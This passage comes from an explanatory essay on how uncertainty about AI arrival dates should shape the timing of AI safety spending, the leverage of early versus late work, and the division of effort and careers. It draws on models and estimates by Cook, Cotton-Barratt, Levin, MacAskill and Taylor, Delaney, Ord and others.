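Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time. The hard case has both the highest spending rate and one of the lowest, because a funder has to spend quickly to have any effect if AGI is close, but does better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve if AGI is far away.

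The exact percentages deserve little confidence. Cook chose the model's roughly 40 inputs after thinking about each for at least five minutes, but sometimes no longer. The model also leaves out research that other people would do anyway, and Cook's team considered this its biggest weakness. A reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought the 2% discount rate was far too high, and a lower one would favour saving. When Cook later drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges he found plausible, the best constant spending rate was only 4–6% a year.

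Their estimate of the available money also went out of date soon. It started from $32.3 billion in the whole movement, including $17 billion that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt a few weeks after they published. Without his money, the movement's wealth had grown by only about 6–7% a year since 2015. In their model, slower growth lowers the best rate of spending, presumably because a funder who expects to have less money has to be more careful, but the best rate is still higher than the rate at which funders were spending.

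*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses an earlier, simpler model that gives lower spending rates, partly because its funder also values any money left over after AGI arrives. Spending peaks at about 3% a year if the median forecast is 2050, and at 5% if the median is only ten years away. If the median is a hundred years away, the best plan is to spend nothing for the first 50 years, so the same model can support Hanson's conclusion for someone who shares his dates.

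Both models can also be used to estimate the value of better forecasts. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. A funder who went from nearly certain of the later forecast to nearly certain of the earlier one could raise her chance of success by about 40% by changing her spending. A funder who moved the other way could raise it by about 20%. But a shift of less than ten percentage points in her confidence in either forecast made almost no difference. Waiting another year for slightly better forecasts is therefore unlikely to be worthwhile.

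Cook and Corlouer also tested a "fire alarm", a moment when everyone knows AGI is coming soon. If it gives six months' notice and the funder can spend a tenth of her money in that time, she does 36% better than with no alarm. To their surprise, the prospect of an alarm made it best to spend more beforehand. Their model assumes that last-minute money achieves little by itself but goes further with existing research and influence, so a funder who has saved everything for the emergency cannot make much use of the warning.

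Plans to do the safety work at the last moment face the same difficulty. One objection to slowing AI down, listed in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, is that developers should get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work. Bostrom (2026) concludes that, under many assumptions, it is best to develop AGI quickly and pause briefly before fully deploying it, but he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A good pause would need trained researchers and an agreement about who stops and for how long, and those take years to arrange.

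### The signs so far

Hanson told AI Impacts that he would change his mind if he saw a new design that made AI systems ten or a hundred times better, instead of 10% better. Gundlach and colleagues credit the transformer with an efficiency gain at least that large, although developers took years to get the full benefit.

Hanson also proposed watching American jobs. Using ratings of about 800 occupations over 20 years, he had found that the kinds of job open to automation hardly changed, and that automation had almost no effect on pay or employment. No clear change has appeared yet, since AI has had little effect on overall employment. Expert opinion has changed much more. In 2019 Hanson could claim that researchers agreed AI was far away, but they no longer agree on that.

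The most alarming sign was METR's November 2026 estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. It also showed how hard such signs are to interpret, because outsiders could not check it and OpenAI's figures suggested a much smaller change. A funder waiting for a clear signal could reasonably have decided that the estimate was not clear enough.

Some forecasters soon changed their predicted dates, but funders and institutions had been slower to respond to the earlier signs. Growiec and Prettner estimated that spending on AI safety was still negligible in 2025, and in 2026 Ord thought that governments, civil society and academics were doing too little to prepare for early arrival. The case for waiting depends on them acting quickly once the signs appear, and they have not yet shown that they will.

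Reading the signs also takes more people than Hanson allowed for. Four METR researchers needed 11 weeks to produce one rough estimate for one company. Hanson thought ten to a hundred people were enough for the whole subject, but a group that size could not produce such estimates regularly for every leading developer and also work out how to respond to the results.

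## Whether work matters more if arrival is early or late

A planner who starts now must still choose which arrival dates to prepare for. Safety procedures for today's leading AI companies are most useful if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while outreach to school pupils pays off only if it takes much longer. The choice depends on how likely each date is, and also on *leverage*, the amount of good that a given effort does if AI arrives at that time. She can compare periods by multiplying the two:

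weight of a period = p × L

Someone planning her work can weight each period by multiplying the chance that transformative AI arrives in it by how much good her work would do in that case. Suppose she gives a 20% chance to arrival in the next five years and a 40% chance to the ten years after that. If a year of her work would do three times as much good in the early case, the weights are 60 and 40, so she should care more about the early period even though it is less likely. If it would do the same good in both cases, the weights are 20 and 40, so she should care more about the later period.

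Forecasters have published many estimates of p but hardly any of L, so the debate about leverage relies on general arguments and rough guesses.

### The case for early arrival

Trevor Levin collects the main arguments for early arrival in *Timelines to what?* (2026), a post on Coefficient Giving's blog. He takes them from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who gives full automation of AI research about a 25% chance by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031.

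The most important argument that work matters more if AI arrives early is that the problem will have been more neglected. The few people who work on it today will have done a large share of all the work anyone ever does on it. If AI arrives late, world leaders and many other people will probably have turned their attention to the risks, and projects now under way will have had time to produce results.

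Early arrival is also easier to plan for. We probably know which companies and countries would build the AI, which general methods they would use and which politicians would be in office, whereas someone preparing for 2045 has to guess all of this. Greenblatt thinks people may also work more productively on a danger that is concrete and close.

He adds that early arrival is riskier because companies and governments would have had less time to prepare. When the risk is higher, safety work can usually reduce it by more, unless the situation is hopeless.

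### Logarithmic returns

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a mathematical version of the argument from neglect. It concerns problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a precise description of human values.

Cotton-Barratt assumes that a certain amount of work will solve the problem and that anything less will achieve nothing. The amount lies somewhere between x and y, and it is equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range. If people have done a total of R units of work by the time they need the solution, the chance that they have solved the problem is

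ln(R/x) / ln(y/x)

One more unit of work raises this chance by about 1 / (R × ln(y/x)), so its value is proportional to 1/R. Suppose, for illustration, that making advanced AI safe will take between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years:

| Total work by the time AI arrives | Chance that it is enough | Chance that one more researcher-year makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 researcher-years | 25% | 1 in 9,200 |
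| 10,000 researcher-years | 50% | 1 in 92,000 |
| 100,000 researcher-years | 75% | 1 in 920,000 |

Every tenfold increase in total work adds 25 percentage points, so one researcher-year adds ten times as much if AI arrives after 1,000 researcher-years as it does if AI arrives after 10,000.

Cotton-Barratt argues that fields of research follow roughly the same rule, because researchers first solve the problems that take the fewest resources. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reached this conclusion in 1978 from the history of science, where the number of first-rate discoveries rose at a steady rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially. Approvals of new drugs in the United States have followed a similar pattern, though there may be other reasons for that.

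To compare two arrival periods, Cotton-Barratt called arrival within 20 years "soon" and arrival in the 50 years after that "later". The value of an extra unit of work aimed at soon (S), relative to one aimed at later (L), is

(p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (R_L / R_S)

The middle term, which allows for the nearsightedness that Ord had described, is the relevance of present work in each case. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the institute for estimates:

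| Quantity | Range of estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival soon, relative to later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work if arrival is soon, relative to later | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by arrival if it is later, relative to soon | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work already done for later arrival, relative to soon | 1 to 10 | 3 |

The first three medians multiply to 3.3. Extra work aimed at early arrival came out about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at later arrival, even though his colleagues thought later arrival more than four times as likely.

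### What growth does to the result

That calculation assumes that work done today has no influence on how much work other people do afterwards. In a second model Cotton-Barratt assumed the opposite, that a field grows exponentially and that its growth is driven by the work it has already attracted. Anyone who makes the field 1% bigger today also makes it 1% bigger in every later year. With logarithmic returns, the benefit is

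ln(1.01 × R) − ln(R) = ln(1.01)

R has dropped out, so the same 1% boost does as much good whether AI arrives soon or late. The value of the work now depends on how easy it is to enlarge the field by 1%, which depends on how small the field is at present. The formula becomes the ratio of the two probabilities times the last ratio in the table, or 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Work aimed at later arrival is now about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival.

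Cotton-Barratt saw the two models as opposite extremes and thought the truth probably lay between them. He concluded that the two kinds of work had broadly similar value, so an unusually good opportunity in either would often beat an ordinary one in the other. The results weakly favoured giving early arrival more attention than it was getting, but he warned that replacing one colleague's estimates with another's could reverse this.

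The result also depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in new ones. With square-root returns, ten times as much total work makes an extra unit only about three times less valuable. The first model then gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2, or about 1, and the advantage of early arrival disappears. AI safety was certainly a new field in 2015, and arguably still is.

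Forecasts have since shifted toward early arrival. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts now think AGI is at least a third as likely to arrive in the next 20 years as in the rest of the century, and Ord thinks transformative AI is more likely than not to arrive within 20 years. If the ratio is one third and the other medians are unchanged, work aimed at early arrival matters five times as much as work aimed at late arrival in the first model, and equally in the second. But people have presumably aimed much more work at early arrival since 2015, so increasing that work by 1% is harder.

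Cotton-Barratt also considered which way people would err without calculating. They like close, concrete problems, which might lead them to do too much work on early arrival. But they also hate to look silly. If early arrival has a 1% chance, then in most of the other 99% of cases it will seem obvious afterwards that it was never going to happen, and it is hard to ask someone to spend 20 years on work that will probably look like a waste. He guessed that the fear of looking silly was stronger. It is much less clear that this holds in 2026, when several forecasters' estimates centre on the next few years.

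### Levin's calculation

Levin applies the idea of leverage to a choice many young people in the field face. Someone can take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028, or go straight into an entry-level policy job. The degree would make her 40% more effective from 2029 until the end of 2036, after which the rest of her career matters more and the degree makes no difference. Otherwise her effectiveness stays the same.

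The degree costs her two years of work and adds 40% to the next eight. It is therefore worth taking if 2029–2036 matters more than 2.5 times as much as 2027–2028, since 1/0.4 is 2.5. Levin works through the choice four times, counting the years differently each time:

| How she counts the years | Importance of 2029–2036 relative to 2027–2028 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| All equal until the median date for transformative AI | 2.5 | Neither |
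| By the chance that transformative AI has not arrived | Just over 2.5 | The degree, barely |
| By the importance of the decisions made in them | 3 | The degree |
| By importance and leverage together | 1 | The job |

For the first version, Levin puts the median at the end of 2033. If she starts work in 2027, she has seven years before transformative AI. If she takes the degree, she has five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is equivalent to seven years of work without it.

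If she uses a distribution instead of the median, she can count the chance that transformative AI arrives after 2033, in which case she would keep benefiting from the degree past that year. The degree then comes out slightly ahead, but its lead depends on the shape of the forecast. With a constant hazard rate and the same median, the two choices are equal again, each worth about 6.3 years of entry-level work.

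Both of these versions treat the arrival of transformative AI as a deadline after which her work is worthless. Levin's next, more fundamental change is to ask when the important decisions will happen, instead of when AI will reach some level of capability. He thinks the decisions that most affect how AI turns out will be spread over the years before and after transformative AI arrives. Some have probably been made already. Others will concern AI systems powerful enough to take control, and if people get through that danger, they will still have to decide what to use AI for.

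In conversation with Levin, Greenblatt endorsed placing about 15% of this *decision importance* before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. These dates are noticeably later than his forecasts for when AI research will be automated. The eight years after the degree contain 45% of the importance, compared with 15% before 2029, so the case for the degree is clearer.

Finally, Levin multiplies each share by an estimate of leverage and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

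| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | Share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

He calls the result a DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage". The period before 2029 now has the largest share instead of the smallest, and taking the job is clearly better than doing the degree. The degree would have to double her effectiveness, instead of raising it by 40%, to make up for the two years she spends studying.

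The multipliers have very little support. Levin took them from the median answers to a slightly different question in Coefficient Giving's 2024 internal survey, and he writes that they may well be totally wrong. His only defense is that the arguments for larger differences in leverage seem about as good as those for smaller ones.

The decision about the master's degree depends little on the exact size of the multiplier. The job is the better choice if work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years, because 45 / (15 × 1.2) is 2.5. Anyone who accepts Greenblatt's figures for decision importance and thinks work has even modestly more leverage if arrival is early should therefore prefer the job. The rescaled shares are more sensitive to the multipliers. For example, multipliers of 2, 1, 1 and 1/2 would give the period before 2029 a share of 32% and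 the period after 2036 a share of 21%.

The calculation also has a mismatch, because Greenblatt's percentages divide decisions by when people make them, while his arguments about neglect concern *worlds* in which AI arrives early or late. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, some important decisions will still come after 2036, in a world that had little time to prepare. Levin's method multiplies those decisions by 1/3 as though AI had arrived late. A more careful version would give each arrival date its own spread of decisions over time, but would need many more guesses.

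Levin points out that a master's degree is a fairly flexible investment, since it remains useful if transformative AI has not arrived by 2029, and he doesn't conclude that nobody should take one. Research aimed at late arrival seems worse to him, because it will face more competition and researchers have to guess what AI systems will be like by then. He isn't sure that the AI safety field as a whole pays too little attention to early arrival.

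### MacAskill and Taylor's doubts

In January 2026, some months before Levin's post, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor had questioned the case for early arrival in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they describe as a rough research note. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research:

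| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable leader | One of today's leading American companies | Probably the United States, perhaps with a new company or a government project | The United States or China, about equally likely |
| Use of ordinary AI by then | Limited outside software | Widespread for years | Part of the whole economy |
| Progress afterwards | Very fast, mostly through better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
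| People who work on AI risk | Rich, but with little time to spend the money well | Several more years of growth | Two more decades of growth, perhaps in a crowded field |

They agree that early arrival is more neglected and that AI is more likely to take control if it comes early. But they think the usual argument leaves out how much the field's money and staff could grow if AI arrives later. The effective altruism movement, which supplies much of both, has grown by about 10–25% a year. By 2035 or 2045, people would also understand the problem better. Some dangers, such as the use of AI to stage a coup, have received in-depth analysis only in the last few years.

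Their more original point concerns what happens if AI does not take over. Let S be the chance of avoiding a takeover and V the value of the future if people avoid one. The expected value of the future is then S × V, and there are two ways to raise it:

- *Takeover impact* comes from making a takeover less likely. Its value is the increase in S times V.
- *Trajectory impact* comes from making the future better if there is no takeover, for example by preventing coups or improving public debate. Its value is S times the increase in V.

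Preventing a takeover achieves much less if the world then falls to a dictator than if it goes on to flourish. So even someone who cares only about takeovers needs to know how V depends on when transformative AI arrives.

MacAskill and Taylor each estimated V by multiplying the chances of avoiding four other failures, each time assuming success so far:

| Chance of success | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
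|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly all resources | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and reach good compromises | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| V, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

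Both put V highest for arrival in 2035. On Taylor's estimates a future without a takeover is worth 29% more if AI research is automated in 2035 than if it is automated in 2027, and on MacAskill's it is worth 54% more. Work that would lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 therefore has to lower it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in 2027 to do as much good. (Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. With this correction 2035 beats 2045 by about 75% on her estimates, instead of the published 93%.)

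The middle date does best because one danger falls as AI arrives later and another rises. If AI arrives early and improves very fast, a few people in the leading country may seize power before anyone can stop them. If it arrives late, China is more likely to lead, and MacAskill and Taylor think a Chinese lead is more likely than an American one to end in extreme concentration of power. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive lead over everyone else in the 2027 scenario and a 30% chance in the 2035 scenario. Her figures for the United States are 85% and 55%. She thinks a tiny group would take control in half of the cases where China leads, compared with 22% of the cases where the United States leads in 2027 and 10% in 2035. The total chance of a tiny group taking control is then about 24% in 2027, mostly from the United States, and about 20% in 2035, mostly from China.

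This pattern depends on Taylor's view that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than an American one. If the two were equally dangerous, Taylor's estimate of the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power would rise steadily, from 79% in 2027 to 92% in 2035 and 94% in 2045.

However, most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the figures for good values and good reflection. If these were the same for both dates, the gap would shrink to about 4% for Taylor and 6% for MacAskill. They are also the hardest figures to defend. The explanations beside them include the phrase "illegible guesses", and Taylor and MacAskill differ by a factor of more than three on the chance that good enough values will prevail.

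MacAskill and Taylor write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 the best date for V. They first expected V to be highest for the latest dates, and changed their minds largely because they realized they had not fully considered China. They want readers to conclude that V matters, whatever its ranking turns out to be. This seems correct, and it also applies to Levin's multipliers, since neither of his reasons for them takes V into account.

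### Why the advice depends on the work

An advantage of 29% or 54% is small compared with the differences in neglect that Cotton-Barratt's colleagues estimated. Suppose that returns are logarithmic and that a researcher can contribute one year of work, but only now. The advantage of 2035 would disappear if the total work done by everyone grew by only 3–6% a year between 2027 and 2035. At 10% a year, the total would more than double in those eight years, and at 25% it would grow sixfold.

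Forethought reaches a similar conclusion by argument. Researchers and policy specialists who already know the field can start direct work immediately, and if AI arrives soon there will be too few of them. MacAskill and Taylor therefore find it plausible that such people can reduce the risk of takeover by enough if AI arrives in 2027 that their work matters more than it would with arrival in 2035, even though the future would be better in the later case.

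Funders are in a different position because they can save their money and spend it later. If a funder's investments grow as fast as the field, her share of the total effort stays the same. With logarithmic returns, she would then reduce the risk as much in 2035 as in 2027, and she would have more leverage in 2035 because V is higher then. If her investments grow by 5% a year while total effort grows by 25%, a dollar saved for 2035 will reduce the risk only about a quarter as much as a dollar spent in 2027, and early arrival has more leverage for her as well.

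MacAskill and Taylor rely more on what the money could buy. If AI arrives in 2027, a funder would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in time, whereas funding could grow gradually if it arrives in 2035. With the later arrival, progress after AI research is automated would probably also be slower, which might leave a period when funders could pay for human-level AI systems to do safety research under human control. A funder could run as many of these systems as she could afford, without recruiting or training anyone. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise funders who want to prevent a takeover to concentrate on scenarios in which AI arrives nearer 2035.

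Work to improve the future in other ways matters more when S, the chance that there will be no takeover, is higher. MacAskill and Taylor think S is higher for later dates, because more people will have worked on the problem and governments will have more warning. To use invented numbers, if S were 60% for 2027 and 80% for 2045, the same improvement in V would be worth a third more in 2045. They acknowledge, however, that today's AI systems may be unusually safe because learning from human writing gives them a good grasp of human values, and that a later kind of AI might lack this advantage.

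MacAskill and Taylor are unsure whether V will be easier or harder to improve if AI arrives late. People will understand the dangers better and have more resources, but they may have less influence. Many people in AI safety now work for the leading AI companies or cooperate with them. They would probably find it harder to reach the people in charge of a government project, and harder still if the project were in China. Since there is no strong reason to expect either effect to be larger, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively advise people doing this work to focus on dates ten or more years away, such as 2045.

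Greenblatt is more sympathetic to this argument than to any other against his position, but he doesn't currently accept that such work should take up a large share of the total or that it has more leverage if AI arrives late. His advice is therefore similar to MacAskill and Taylor's for an experienced safety researcher, but differs from theirs for someone who works on, say, the moral status of AI systems.

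### Where people really disagree

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists considerations on both sides, several of which are described above. Two of the others look like opposites but follow from the same principle.

Delaney calls one approach "firefighting". Someone who thinks that AI will probably go well may expect most disasters to occur if it arrives unusually early. The typical disaster might come at the 20th percentile of her forecast, so she should prepare for that date. He calls the other approach "playing to your outs", after card players who plan for the few cards that could still save them. Someone who thinks that AI will probably go badly may expect people to succeed only if they have a long time to prepare, so she should assume that they will have that time.

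Delaney refers here to a *logistic success curve*, on which effort makes the most difference when the chance of success is near 50%. If that chance is q, a small amount of extra effort raises it in proportion to q × (1 − q). The next table shows this effect for some invented values of q.

| Chance of success if AI arrives early | Chance of success if AI arrives late | Leverage of early arrival relative to late |
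|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.36 |
| 30% | 70% | 1 |
| 50% | 90% | 2.8 |
| 80% | 95% | 3.4 |

All four people in the table agree that early arrival is more dangerous, but they disagree about whether work should focus on early or late arrival. The greater danger is a reason to prioritize early arrival only if success in that case is not already very unlikely. Their disagreement may be the most important one for technical safety research, and a better timeline forecast would not help settle it.

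People also disagree about whether preparation for one arrival date can be adapted to another. Delaney thinks it is easier to switch from preparing for early arrival to preparing for late arrival than the reverse, because if AI takes longer than expected, there is time to make a new plan. Greenblatt likewise expects most work on early arrival to remain useful later. Delaney makes an exception for work that must be done in many sequential steps or needs years to grow, such as negotiating some kinds of international agreement or building a movement. MacAskill and Taylor agree that researchers who prepare for early arrival also build a community that can later turn to other problems, but they warn that some work for late arrival needs to begin now.

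Some other considerations vary from person to person. Many people in the field are at the start of their careers and will have more influence in ten years, which favours preparing for late arrival. Those who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to adopt AI safety rules may also prefer to prepare for arrival under a later administration. Delaney thinks employees of leading AI companies and people in key government posts should concentrate on very early arrival, and high-school students on much later dates, even if they all believe the same forecast.

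Delaney finds the reasons to focus on early arrival slightly stronger and suggests acting on roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast. He calls this very simplistic, says he agrees with Ord about broad timelines, and notes that in theory planners should weigh their impact at every possible date. The earlier rule for choosing a date to be ready also picks a percentile below the median, but it depends on how harmful it would be to be late, while Delaney's depends on where effort does the most good.

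People who adopt Delaney's rule will still prepare for very different dates, depending on whose forecast they use. The 30th percentile is early 2029 in the forecast Kokotajlo published earlier in 2026, around 2033 in Ord's, and in the mid-2040s for the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert. Part of the gap is due to the forecasts' different thresholds. But someone who follows Kokotajlo would skip the master's degree, while someone who follows the median expert would have time for the degree and a decade or more of work afterwards.

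## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

One person has to choose between the master's degree and the job, but a group can have some members do each. It usually should, even if they all agree about the forecast. The first people to prepare for a given arrival date can take the most useful tasks, so those who join them later add less. A group whose members are all preparing for the most likely date could therefore do more good by having a few of them prepare for another.

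### The simplest rule

Suppose a group has a budget of 1. Some of the work it could pay for helps only if transformative AI arrives early, say within five years, and the rest helps only if AI arrives later. Early arrival has probability p, and the group spends a share s of its budget preparing for it. Returns are again logarithmic, so the group should choose s to maximise

p × ln(s) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s)

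As in the choice between spending and saving, the best s balances the gain in one case against the loss in the other:

p/s = (1 − p)/(1 − s), so s = p

A group that gives early arrival a 20% chance should therefore spend 20% of its budget on it. If each doubling of the work does w times as much good in the early case, the best share becomes

s = pw / (pw + 1 − p)

With p = 20% and w = 3, this is 0.6/1.4, or 43%.

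| Chance of early arrival | Early leverage a third as large | Equal leverage | Early leverage three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 4% | 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 8% | 20% | 43% |
| 35% | 15% | 35% | 62% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 75% |

A planner who knew only that the median was 20 years away would spend nothing on early arrival.

Avoiding the extremes matters much more than getting the share exactly right. With a 20% chance of early arrival and equal leverage, a group that spends 10% on early arrival instead of 20% loses as much as if it had kept the right split and given up 4% of its budget. If it spends only 1%, the loss is equivalent to 35% of its budget. It helps that small errors do little harm, because nobody knows w. A group that can't decide whether w is 1 or 3 could spend 30% on early arrival and lose the equivalent of less than 4% of its budget in either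 case.

The rule depends on diminishing returns. If the thousandth researcher were as useful as the first, the group should put everything into whichever date has the larger weight. With p = 20% and w = 3, the weights are 60 for early arrival and 80 for late, so early arrival would get nothing. A single researcher or small donor is roughly in this position because her contribution hardly changes the total, so she should usually specialise.

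She should also consider what others are doing, since the rule describes the best split of everyone's work combined. If leverage is equal, the chance of early arrival is 20%, and 100 of the 1,000 people in a field are preparing for it, then the next 125 people to join should all prepare for early arrival too. That would bring the share to 20%, or 225 out of 1,125. If AI arrives late, many more people will have joined by then, and their work counts towards the late total. But that future growth is also a main reason for thinking w is 3, so a group that includes it in the total should use a smaller w to avoid counting neglect twice.

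*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* applies a related idea to one donor's giving. If she knew when transformative AI would arrive, she would give an equal share of her money each year until then. Since she doesn't, she can average the yearly shares for the possible dates, weighted by their probabilities. With a 20% chance that she has five years and an 80% chance that she has 20, she should give 0.2 × 1/5 + 0.8 × 1/20 of her money this year, or 8%. Planning for 20 years alone would give 5%. The model leaves out investment returns, and its author advises recalculating before each donation, because the forecast changes as time passes without AI's arrival, even if nothing else has changed.

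A group should update its split in the same way, but the share for early arrival doesn't have to shrink. With a constant hazard rate and a median of 20 years, the chance of arrival within the next five years is always 16%. After two decades without transformative AI, the group would still be right to spend 16% of its effort on early arrival.

### Work that helps at both dates

Much real work would be of some use whenever AI arrived. At the best split, a little more early work and a little more late work add the same expected benefit. Suppose that a general project is a fraction k_E as effective as specialised work if AI arrives early, and a fraction k_L as effective if it arrives late. Then the group should start moving money to it if

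k_E + k_L > 1

A project that is 70% as good as specialised work in the early case and 40% as good in the late case passes this test. The test does not depend on the probability p, so people with very different forecasts can agree to fund the project.

*Enough about AI timelines*, an essay by the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, goes further. It argues that most changes in forecasts are irrelevant to anyone with a strong plan, and that a plan which depends on every small change is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. The essay is right about small changes, but a campaign for a pause may need years to win enough political support, so the campaign's k_E could be low.

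General work can also become less attractive as forecasts move earlier. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the non-profit careers adviser 80,000 Hours, said on its podcast that in about 2016 he was urging people to work on AI. He kept building the effective altruism movement himself, partly because its members could switch to whichever problem turned out to be most pressing. As forecasts moved earlier, he thought the case for working directly on AI grew stronger, and he has done so for the last few years.

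Early work may keep a fraction k of its value when AI arrives late, while late work is useless when AI arrives early. The best share for early work is then the earlier result divided by 1 − k, up to the whole budget. Greenblatt's view fits this case, since he expects most work on early arrival to remain useful later. He gives a 25% chance that AI research is fully automated by September 2028. With that probability and w = 3, the best share is 50% if early work keeps none of its value, and 100% if it keeps half. So someone can think early arrival is unlikely and still reasonably advise almost everyone to prepare for it.

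### Hedging against early arrival and betting on it

Ord distinguishes hedging against early arrival from betting on it. A group hedges if it gives early arrival somewhat more effort than the raw probability would justify, since that is when people will be least prepared. It bets if it plans as though early arrival will happen. The 43% share above is a hedge, because most of the effort still goes to the later dates that the group thinks more likely. To see how far a group has gone beyond hedging, we can run the rule backwards:

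p = s / (s + w × (1 − s))

If w is 3, a group that puts 90% of its effort into early arrival is acting as though early arrival has a 75% chance.

Ord thinks that governments, civil society and academics do far too little to hedge against early arrival. He thinks people who already work on AI risk hedge a great deal, and that some may have started to bet on early arrival. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see what the whole field is doing. His evidence is that he hears many more calls for work on very early arrival than on late arrival. This evidence is weak, since people may call most loudly for work that nobody is doing.

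Greenblatt replies that most people in the field, or at least most of its best workers, should focus on early arrival. Levin's position in *Timelines to what?* is somewhere between the two.

Another of Ord's readers thinks the specialists are hedging badly. In this reader's view, they do too little to delay AI and too much alignment research, which is less likely to succeed if time is short. Researchers working on other problems, such as how to share power or wealth after AI arrives, hardly ever ask how to solve them if AI came in three years. If that is true, a field could be full of people who believe in early arrival and still have few plans that would work in time.

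Another objection is that betting on early arrival can do harm if the bet is wrong. Some AI companies have justified building the most advanced systems by saying that AI is coming soon anyway and that careful developers should lead. Building these systems speeds up AI progress. The objection applies mainly to people who start, fund or join such companies, and much less to people who test existing safety methods.

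Nobody seems to have counted how the field divides its people and money between preparing for early and late arrival, so it is unclear whether specialists put too much into early arrival. Ord's claim about governments requires less precise data, because a government that devotes almost no effort to early arrival would gain a lot by shifting a little toward it, even if its officials think 20% is too high.

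### Long projects

Ord's advice to keep some effort for late arrival comes partly from his own career. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival, he thought there was no time to write another. A book takes about five years to have an effect, including planning, finding a publisher, writing, waiting for publication, and another year or more for people to act on it. But he gives transformative AI only a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in the next five years, so a new book would keep 80% of its expected value. He now thinks he gave too much weight to his worry about time.

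By the same calculation, a ten-year project keeps more than half its value under Ord's forecast and more than 80% under that of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, but only about a quarter under the one Kokotajlo published earlier in 2026.

The 80% figure treats early and late arrival as equally important. If work has three times as much leverage in the early case, then the cases in which the book is too late carry 43% of the weight, and the book keeps only 57% of its value. To match a project that takes effect immediately, a book that came out in time would have to be 1.75 times as useful, rather than 1.25 times. Ord agrees that neglect sometimes matters more than the chance of being late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time after allowing for early arrival, because people's best options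 are often several times better than their second best.

Some long projects grow much larger over time. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord also lists doctorates, foundational research and careers in large organisations or governments. These examples all succeeded, so they show that long projects can achieve a lot but not how often they do.

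Preparing for late arrival also means preparing for a different world. By 2035, American limits on chip exports will have given China 13 years to build its own chip industry. AI may have put more than a tenth of workers out of work, which would make voters far more willing to regulate it. Ord therefore suggests considering policies that have no chance today and spending less time on the daily news about AI. He also warns against compromising one's values to please those now running companies and governments, or making claims that will look foolish if transformative AI takes another decade.

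### Who should prepare for which date

If a field needs people to prepare for several possible arrival dates, it should assign each person to the date where they have the greatest relative advantage. Suppose a senior safety researcher could do 10 units of useful work if AI arrives in three years and 12 if it arrives in 15, while a student could do 1 and 10. The senior researcher is better at both. But if she prepares for early arrival and the student for late, they do 10 units for each date, while swapping them gives 1 unit for early arrival and 12 for late.

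Todd similarly thinks that someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential government post might be able to do 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. A student whose ability will grow tenfold should prepare for late arrival unless she is very confident that AI will arrive early. Even if early arrival has three times the leverage, preparing for it is better only if its probability, p, is above about 77%, where 3p exceeds 10 × (1 − p). Established people have less to gain from waiting, so Todd thinks they can concentrate on early arrival.

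He thinks a person somewhere in between becomes more able to help each year, but the same work achieves less as more people join, so the best date for her to aim for is a little later than the earliest plausible one.

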